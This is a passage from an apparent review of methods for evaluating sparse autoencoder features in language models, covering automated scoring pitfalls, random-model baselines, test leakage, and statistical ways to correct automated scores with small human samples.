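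Low scores could also mean that the language model had written unsuitable texts. To check this, human annotators compared new passages with a feature's activating examples without knowing where the passages came from. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, they rated 79% as indistinguishable from the examples and only one as unrelated. They rated 83% of the passages that did activate the feature as indistinguishable.

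The texts looked right to human raters, and only running the model showed that the feature hadn't fired on them. This is unusually direct evidence that the raters wouldn't have caught the failure.

Sensitivity and automated scores can also favor different SAEs. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider, both in the Gemma set and across seven designs. In Chanin's reruns, the wider of two SAEs had the higher automated score. A researcher who chose between SAEs by automated score alone could therefore pick one whose features more often fail to fire.

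### SAEs trained on random models

Researchers can also run the whole pipeline on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several altered versions of them. (A transformer is the type of network behind nearly all current language models.)

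| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Fully randomized | Replaced all weights with random numbers of similar size |
| Randomized except embeddings | Kept only the weights that convert between tokens and the model's internal activity |
| Before training | Used the model's original random starting weights |
| Noise control | Kept the trained weights but gave the model fresh random input for every token |

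Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 features from each SAE and scored the explanations by fuzzing. For the largest model, the AUROC curves for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, randomized versions scored lower than trained ones. This may help explain why Bricken and colleagues found that automated scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

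A random network can produce clear features because each token always enters it as the same list of numbers. The random layers scramble those numbers, but the token remains recognizable, so an SAE can learn a feature for it. In a fully randomized model, for example, one feature fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark".

To measure this, Heap and colleagues computed how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens:

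H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log₂ pᵥ

In this formula, pᵥ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token v. The result is zero if a feature fires only on "Stark". For the postponement feature's five example sentences, it would be about 1.7. In trained models, this spread increased in later layers, as expected if features there represent more abstract concepts. In randomized models, it was generally lower and didn't increase in the same way. Only the trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still got high scores.

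Whether this is a failure of automated scoring depends on what the score is meant to show. A feature that fires on "Stark" is easy to understand, so a high score would be correct, but it would not show that the model had learned anything. Heap and colleagues write that SAEs on trained models may well capture more than those on random ones, and they cite work on board games in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models.

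A human rater would probably also rate the "Stark" feature highly, but might catch an error that the score does not reflect. The feature's explanation was about people or things with authority over something, which has nothing to do with when the feature fires. Someone who looked at a few dozen features from the same SAE would also be more likely to notice that nearly all of them were about single tokens.

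### SAEs with random parts

Instead of randomizing the language model, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept it intact and prevented parts of the SAE from learning. They used three kinds of restricted SAE:

- frozen decoder: each feature's direction stays at its random starting value
- soft-frozen decoder: the direction can change, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value
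- frozen encoder: the weights that determine what activates each feature stay random, but training can still change the activation threshold and the feature's direction

GPT-4o-mini explained 200 features from each SAE and tested the explanations by detection, on 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages per feature. For one common SAE design, the fully trained version averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen version averaged 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper gives both). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high automated score is not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

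Their result is weaker evidence against the automated score than it looks. Detection depends only on where a feature fires, which the encoder determines, and the encoder was free to learn in the soft-frozen SAE. The frozen encoder is the relevant control, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. Even with a frozen encoder, some high scores are unsurprising because the strongest examples for a random direction often share a topic, as in the BERT study.

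The soft-frozen directions weren't very random either. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn 37 degrees from its starting point, which is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared the SAEs on other tests, such as how well a single feature identifies a concept and how cleanly people can edit facts through the features. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in about two-thirds of those comparisons, although the gaps were often small. We can't tell how much of the small gap in automated scores is due to chance, because those scores come from a single run.

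Korznikov and colleagues found that trained SAEs were still only 3% to 8% ahead of the best restricted ones when they used five features to identify each concept instead of one. They ran this test because SAE features might work in groups, in which case individual features need not be meaningful. They say they are criticizing the evaluation methods, not rejecting SAEs altogether.

They also read some of the top-scoring features from the restricted SAEs and found clear themes, such as expressions about future events and deadlines. Human raters would therefore probably have rated these features highly too. Those ratings would be correct about whether people can understand the features, but they wouldn't show that the language model uses the same concepts.

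### Tests that a scorer can pass without reading the explanation

The way a fuzzing test is built can reveal its answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Each activating passage is 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the strongest activation is on the middle (ninth) token. The marks in non-activating passages are almost never on that token.

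Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked therefore gets almost every answer right, without using the explanation. This rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that scored the same runs. Balanced accuracy averages the share of activating passages accepted and the share of non-activating passages rejected, so guessing gives 0.5.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the program's code. If the marks in non-activating passages were instead placed completely at random, the rule would score 0.880 and no longer have a clear lead. But the number of marks also reveals the answer, because non-activating passages have 3.6 on average and activating ones 1.9. Chen found similar clues in other tests.

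| Test | Rule that ignores the explanation | Score of the rule | Score of the language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, GPT-2 small | "Yes" if the middle token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, GPT-2 small | Decide by the number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, Gemma 2 2B | Decide by the number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Fuzzing in the current Delphi | "Yes" unless the 25th token has a mark | 0.978 | no stored runs |
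| OpenAI's simulation of neurons | Predict activity on the first five passages | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The last row gives correlations instead of balanced accuracies. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most activating passages first, but GPT-4 simulated the neurons without being given that order. Chen also found that, in tests built with Delphi's code, 10 of the 50 test examples for each feature were not really held out, because they were also among the examples given to the explainer.

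There is little sign that language models use the position clue. For each scorer, the clue gave the wrong answer on only 16 passages: 11 activating ones with no mark in the middle and 5 non-activating ones with a mark there. The scorers usually answered these correctly. Chen couldn't rule out that they use the number of marks, since their accuracy was somewhat higher on features where that rule worked well.

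Chen also tested simulation on passages cut from ordinary text at random positions, which removes the position clue. On 49 features, predictions by Jev, a commercial model, had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations, compared with 0.013 when it was given explanations of other features. The correlation for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.194 to 0.019 in the same comparison, so both models were using the explanations.

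Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's passages were higher, at 0.478, but the two sets also differed in length and composition. The feature rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.73, and Chen concludes that the study did not show harm to rankings. With one scorer and 49 features, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The risk that a score reflects something other than the explanation is greater when researchers train their own scorer. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.526 with the real activations. The same kind of model reached 0.438 when trained without any explanations.

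Chen recommends reporting the best score that a rule can get without the explanation next to every automated score. It would also be possible to remove the clues from the marks. For any rule that looks only at the marks, the balanced accuracy is at most

½(1 + D)

where D measures how different the marks are in the two kinds of passage, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. If the test's builder copies the pattern of marks from activating passages to non-activating ones, D is zero and no such rule can beat guessing. Chen derived this fix but hasn't tested it.

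Human raters might not have done better on these tests. After a few hundred passages, a person could notice that the right answer usually has a mark in the middle and start choosing answers that way without understanding the feature. Paulo and Belrose reduced this risk by balancing the number of marks in their intruder test. Someone who inspected the test alongside the correct answers would be much more likely to find the problem than someone who only took it.

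## Using a small human sample to check and correct automated scores

Scoring more features doesn't remove an error that all the automated scores share. But people can assess a hundred features in a few hours, and comparing their scores with the automated ones shows roughly how large the error is. How much we learn from such a sample depends on how we choose the features and whether we want to know about the whole SAE or one feature.

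### Correcting an average

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in the journal *Science* in 2023. As *Local Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes it, the method first makes an estimate from the predictions alone and then uses the trusted data to correct the bias. For SAE features, the predictions are automated scores and the trusted measurements are human scores on the same scale:

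estimate = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ + (1/n) Σⱼ (hⱼ − aⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the automated score of feature i, and hⱼ is the human score of feature j. The first sum covers all N features, and the second covers only the n features that people assessed.

Suppose an SAE has 16,000 features with an average automated score of 0.82. People assess 100 features chosen at random and give them an average of 0.70, while the automated average for the same 100 is 0.80. Adding the difference of −0.10 to 0.82 gives a corrected estimate of 0.72. This is higher than the human average of 0.70 because the sample's automated average was 0.02 below that of the whole SAE, which suggests that the sampled features were slightly worse than average.

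The correction doesn't require a good scorer. Even if the automated scores were random numbers, the estimate would be very noisy but still right on average, because the second sum subtracts whatever the scores add to the first.

### How much human work it saves

A random human sample gives an unbiased average without any automated scores, so the only thing they add is precision. A weighted form of the method, PPI++, lets us choose how much to rely on them:

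estimate = h̄ + λ(A − ā)

In this formula, h̄ and ā are the average human and automated scores in the sample, and A is the automated average over all features. Setting λ to 1 gives the first formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the automated scores. If N is much larger than n, A is practically exact, and the variance of the estimate is

(σₕ² − 2λrσₕσₐ + λ²σₐ²) / n

where σₕ and σₐ are the standard deviations of the two kinds of score and r is their correlation. The variance is smallest when λ = rσₕ/σₐ, and it is then

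(1 − r²)σₕ² / n

An estimate from the human sample alone has a variance of σₕ²/n. When the sample is combined with automated scores, people therefore need to assess only 1 − r² times as many features for the same precision. The table uses the correlations that Paulo and Belrose found between automated scores and human accuracy.

| Automated method | r | 1 − r² | Features to assess instead of 400 |
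|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 | 0.29 | 118 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.52 | 210 |
| Detection | 0.50 | 0.75 | 300 |

These savings are uncertain because the correlations are uncertain. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.84 runs from 0.74 to 0.90, so people could still have to assess anywhere from 19% to 45% of the features.

The weight matters when the correlation is modest. If human and automated scores have the same spread, the unweighted formula has a variance of 2(1 − r)σₕ²/n. Detection would then not reduce the number of human scores needed, and a method with a correlation below 0.5 would make the estimate less precise than the human scores alone.

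Suppose we want to estimate the average human score to within 3 percentage points (a 95% interval), and the human scores have a standard deviation of 25 points. People would have to assess 267 features. With 15 intruder questions per feature and 50 seconds per question, that is 56 hours of work, or about $830 at $15 an hour. Using Claude's scores as well would cut this to 79 features, 16 hours and $250. The saving is modest for a single SAE but larger for dozens of SAEs or with expensive raters. Researchers can calculate sample sizes with the R package that accompanies *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026).

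As of October 2026, no published study seems to have used prediction-powered inference on SAE features. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) cites related work by the method's inventors, a 2025 paper by Angelopoulos and others on evaluating AI models at the lowest cost. For SAEs, the closest work may be a 2026 paper on statistical tests for validating features, which *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify* (2026) cites.

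### Which features to sample

The correction is unbiased only if every feature included in the average has a chance of being sampled. If raters skip the features they find confusing, the SAE will look better than it is. The correction also applies only to the pipeline and SAE it was estimated on, because the gap between human and automated scores may differ with another scorer, corpus or SAE.

*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) shows why checking automated scores against human scores matters when comparing SAE designs. The paper proposes a design called RouteSAE. People and GPT-4o scored the same 100 random RouteSAE features, and for most features the two scores differed by less than 2 points. When GPT-4o was used to compare designs, RouteSAE's average scores were above 4.4, while a TopK SAE's fell from just over 4.0 to about 3.7 as more features were active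 per token.

The human check gives little support to that ranking. It measured the size of each difference but not its direction, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o's errors cancel out. It also covered only RouteSAE features, so it can't show whether GPT-4o scores TopK SAE features just as leniently. The paper describes the averages as indicative rather than definitive.

With the same amount of work, people could have scored 50 features from each design, and the average signed gap between human and automated scores would have given a correction for each design. If the gaps on single features have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between the two corrections would be accurate to within about 0.4 points. That is barely precise enough to detect a lead of 0.4 to 0.7 points, so 100 features from each design would have been better.

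### Why a correct average does not validate a single feature

Suppose an automated scorer rates half of the features 0.3 too high and the other half 0.3 too low. The errors average to zero, so the average score is right even though every individual score is badly wrong.

Real errors are less extreme, but the same problem remains. If we use an automated score to predict the human score of one feature, the typical error is

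σₕ√(1 − r²)

If human scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the error in predicting a single feature's human score from its automated score has a standard deviation of about 14 points for r = 0.84 and 22 points for r = 0.50. The 95% range around the prediction is roughly ±27 points or ±42 points, respectively. Assessing 10,000 other features would determine the average very precisely but barely narrow these ranges.

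The error is larger still for features that researchers pick for their high automated scores. If a feature's automated score is two standard deviations above average, we should expect its human score to be only 2r standard deviations above average, which is one standard deviation for r = 0.50. If both scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the scorer overrates such a feature by 25 points more than it overrates the average feature. Subtracting the average gap would not remove those extra 25 points.

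### Rating one explanation on a whole dataset

To find out whether a particular explanation is right, people have to check it, preferably on more than its best examples. Oikarinen and colleagues presented an affordable way to do this at a 2025 workshop, and *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) is the final version of that work. It covers neurons in two vision networks rather than SAE features, but the same statistics would apply.

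The measure is the correlation, over a whole dataset, between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept named in the explanation. It resembles simulation, except that people decide where the concept is present. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, each judgement of an image cost $0.004, including the fee. Three raters for each of 50,000 images therefore cost $600, and doing this for a few thousand neurons could cost about $1 million.

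Most of that money would go on images that neither activate the neuron nor show the concept. Importance sampling instead picks the informative images more often and then gives each of them less weight. The ideal probability of picking image x is

q*(x) ∝ |ā(x) c̄(x)|

where ā and c̄ are the activation and the concept label, each measured from its average. Nobody knows the labels before the study, so the researchers used guesses from SigLIP, a model that judges how well an image matches a text. They drew 80% of the images according to these guesses and 20% uniformly. In the result, each image has the weight p(x)/q(x), its probability under uniform sampling divided by its actual probability.

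For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 text passages are about postponed events, and a cheap model flags 200 passages, including 90 of those 100. A uniform sample of 180 passages would contain fewer than two relevant ones on average, and about one sample in six would contain none. If we instead draw 80% of the sample from the flagged passages and the rest from all 10,000, about 65 will be relevant. A flagged passage is then about 200 times as likely to be drawn as an unflagged one, so we give it about 1/200 of the weight. The sample can still include unflagged passages, so relevant ones that the cheap model missed can contribute to the estimate.

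Detection tests also oversample activating passages, but usually without this reweighting.

Guided sampling helps most when the model guiding it recognizes the concept well. In a test reported in *Beyond Top Activations*, SigLIP recognized the concept almost perfectly (an AUROC of at least 0.99) for about half of the 2,048 neurons. For these neurons, guided sampling with 180 images reduced the relative error in the correlation from 68% to 9%. For the 217 neurons where SigLIP did little better than guessing, the error was 27% with or without guided sampling.

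The researchers also tried choosing images by the square of the neuron's activation, with no guide model. This worked less well than using SigLIP but much better than uniform sampling. The method would suit SAE features well, since the pipeline has already recorded their activations.

### Rare concepts and careless raters

The researchers estimate that a Mechanical Turk rater gives the wrong answer about 23% of the time. This is a serious problem for rare concepts, because the right answer is "no" for nearly all the images, and the wrong "yes" answers on those images far outnumber the correct ones.

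Bayes' rule shows how badly. If the concept is in a share π of the images and each rater errs at rate η, the probability that it is present after m raters have all said "yes" is

π(1 − η)ᵐ / [π(1 − η)ᵐ + (1 − π)ηᵐ]

The table shows this probability for a concept that appears in 1% of the images. The probability is very different with a more careful rater, who errs 13% of the time.

| Raters, all answering "yes" | 23% error | 13% error |
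|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 6% |
| 2 | 10% | 31% |
| 3 | 27% | 75% |
| 5 | 81% | 99% |

If two raters say "yes" and one says "no", the "no" cancels one "yes" and leaves a single "yes", as in the top row. A majority vote would record the concept as present, although its probability of being present is only 3% at a 23% error rate.

*Beyond Top Activations* uses Bayesian Rating Aggregation, which labels each image with the probability that it contains the concept. The starting value π can be the same for every image (5% in the study) or come from SigLIP. If each vote has a 23% chance of being wrong, three "yes" votes raise the probability from 5% to 66%. If SigLIP gives a starting value of 60%, two "yes" votes and one "no" raise it to 83%.

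The calculation assumes that raters err independently and equally often on every image. In practice, several raters may misjudge the same ambiguous image. Few would mistake a sentence about soup for one about a postponed event, so 3% is probably too pessimistic for easy cases. The researchers also tried a model that let the error rate vary by image, but it did slightly worse than the simple one.

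Another solution is to use better raters. In a validation test with 10 neurons, Fleiss's kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for several raters, was 0.40 for the crowd workers. Three of the researchers rated 150 images for each of the same neurons, and their kappa was 0.77. In the main study, the crowd's kappa was 0.19 for one network and 0.27 for the other. Some of the disagreement came from explanations such as "Undetermined Selectivity", which don't describe anything a rater can look for in a photograph.

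### What guided sampling and pooling save

According to the abstract of *Beyond Top Activations*, guided sampling cuts the number of images needed about 13-fold, and pooling cuts the number of ratings per image about 3-fold. Together they cut the cost about 40-fold. In a simulation, pooling without guided sampling needed 25 times as many ratings as the two methods together, so most of the saving came from guided sampling.

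The main study covered 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs, with 180 images and three raters for each. It cost $2,160, and the researchers estimate that the usual approach would have cost about $90,000 for the same accuracy. In the 2025 version, they had claimed larger savings, about 30-fold from sampling and 5-fold from pooling, for a cost of $720 instead of $108,000. The later figures should replace the 2025 ones.

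At $2.16 per explanation, the expected error in the correlation was still about 20% when starting from SigLIP's guesses and 25% without them. That is accurate enough to compare averages over 100 neurons, but it gives only a rough estimate for a single neuron. Text would cost more because judging a passage takes longer than judging a photograph, which people can do in about a second. At 10 seconds per passage, the same 540 judgements would take an hour and a half and cost $22.50 at $15 an hour.

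In the validation test, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 100 human judgements per explanation combined with SigLIP's guesses, or 800 human judgements alone. The researchers therefore recommend automated evaluation when the budget allows fewer than 100 judgements, the combination from 100 to 1,000, and human judgements alone above that. These thresholds come from a test on ten neurons and everyday photographs, which SigLIP recognizes well. For a feature that fires on an obscure grammatical pattern, human judgements would probably be worth buying on a much smaller budget.

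Mixing in a model's guesses is also risky. Linear Explanations, the method that performed best in the main study, itself used a SigLIP model to find its explanations. The table shows the average correlations for one of the two networks, a vision transformer.

| Explanation method | Same starting value for every image | SigLIP's guesses as starting values |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.10 | 0.25 |
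| CLIP-Dissect | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| MAIA | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| INVERT | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| DnD | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Linear Explanations was clearly ahead of CLIP-Dissect when SigLIP's guesses were used (p = 0.004), but the two methods were practically tied without them (p = 0.43). The guesses may have removed noise, but they may also have favored explanations that a similar model had chosen. Replacing SigLIP with its successor, SigLIP 2, gave similar results, but this doesn't rule out such a bias because the two models are closely related.

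Prediction-powered inference avoids this weakness because it subtracts the model's average error instead of letting the model influence the human answers. Anyone who pools human ratings with a model's guesses should also report the result without the guesses, as the researchers did here.

### Reusing labels that people have already made

When a dataset already has human labels, researchers can compare features with those labels without hiring annotators. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) similarly used known properties of a language model's input texts. It interpreted each feature as the property that best predicted when the feature fired, measured by F1.

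Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, worked in the other direction, from concepts to features, using SAEs for two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. For each labelled concept, such as a striped belly on a bird, they looked for a small group of features that together fire on the images showing it. A group can capture a concept that no single feature does, because SAEs often split a concept into several narrower features.

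The procedure builds the group one feature at a time. Suppose 100 images show a striped belly, and feature A fires on 50 of them and on 5 other images. Its F1 is 0.65. The procedure then sets aside the images A covered and picks the feature that best matches the rest. Feature B fires on 30 more images with a striped belly and 5 more without one, which raises the group's F1 to 0.84. The next best feature would add 5 images with a striped belly and 20 without one, lowering the F1 to 0.79, so the procedure stops with A and B.

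A larger SAE has more features to choose from and so gets better matches by luck. To correct for this, Klotz and colleagues subtract the score that an untrained SAE of the same size gets on the same procedure. This precaution is useful because features from random networks can do well on automated tests.

A feature can still match a label by accident. If birds with striped bellies mostly appear in forests, a feature for forests would match the label "striped belly" fairly well. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute, for example a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. When the belly changes from plain to striped, features matched to "striped belly" should switch on, those matched to "plain belly" should switch off, and a feature for forests should not change.

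Larger SAEs matched the labels better but responded less reliably to these changes, and Klotz and colleagues recommend SAEs of moderate size. In their tests, only their own two measures reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

This approach can only find concepts that someone has labelled. A clear feature for birds seen from below gets no credit if the labels don't mention viewpoint. The score therefore measures how well an SAE covers a given list of concepts, not how many of its features people can understand. For text, parts of speech would be a good place to start, because large labelled collections exist and raters tend to overlook grammar.

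### Matching the design to the purpose

| Purpose | What people assess | How to use the result |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the average quality of an SAE | A random sample of its features | Correct the automated average |
| Comparing SAEs | A random sample from each SAE | Correct each average separately |
| Screening a large set of features | Random samples of the kept and the discarded features | Estimate the mistakes in each group |
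| Relying on one feature | That feature, in many trials | Use the human score itself |
| Checking coverage of known concepts | Nothing new, if labels exist | Match features to the labels |

If we know each SAE's average to within 3 points, we know the difference between two SAEs only to within about 4.2 points. Telling apart two SAEs that differ by 2 points would therefore take about four and a half times as many assessed features. Automated scores that vary too much from run to run save little work, so their stability is worth checking first.

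Screening requires only a rough idea of how often the cutoff is wrong, not exact scores. Suppose a cutoff keeps 12,000 of 16,000 features. People assess 100 kept features and 100 discarded ones, and find that 85 of the kept features and 30 of the discarded ones are clear. We can estimate that the kept set contains 10,200 clear features and that the cutoff lost about 1,200, or roughly one clear feature in ten. If that is too many, a lower cutoff would save some of them but also keep more bad ones. For a stricter standard, such as at most 5% bad features, assessing about 60 features is enough if none is bad.

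A researcher who wants to rely on one feature, such as to detect deception or steer a model, should have people test that feature directly. A hundred intruder questions would take about 80 minutes, cost about $21, and measure the feature's score to within about 10 points. Several people should share the questions, because one person answering them all would start to recognize the feature. The passages should come from more than one kind of text, because the feature may seem to have one meaning in one kind of text and a different meaning in another, as neuron 221 did. Someone who plans to steer with the feature also needs to read text the model produces while being steered.
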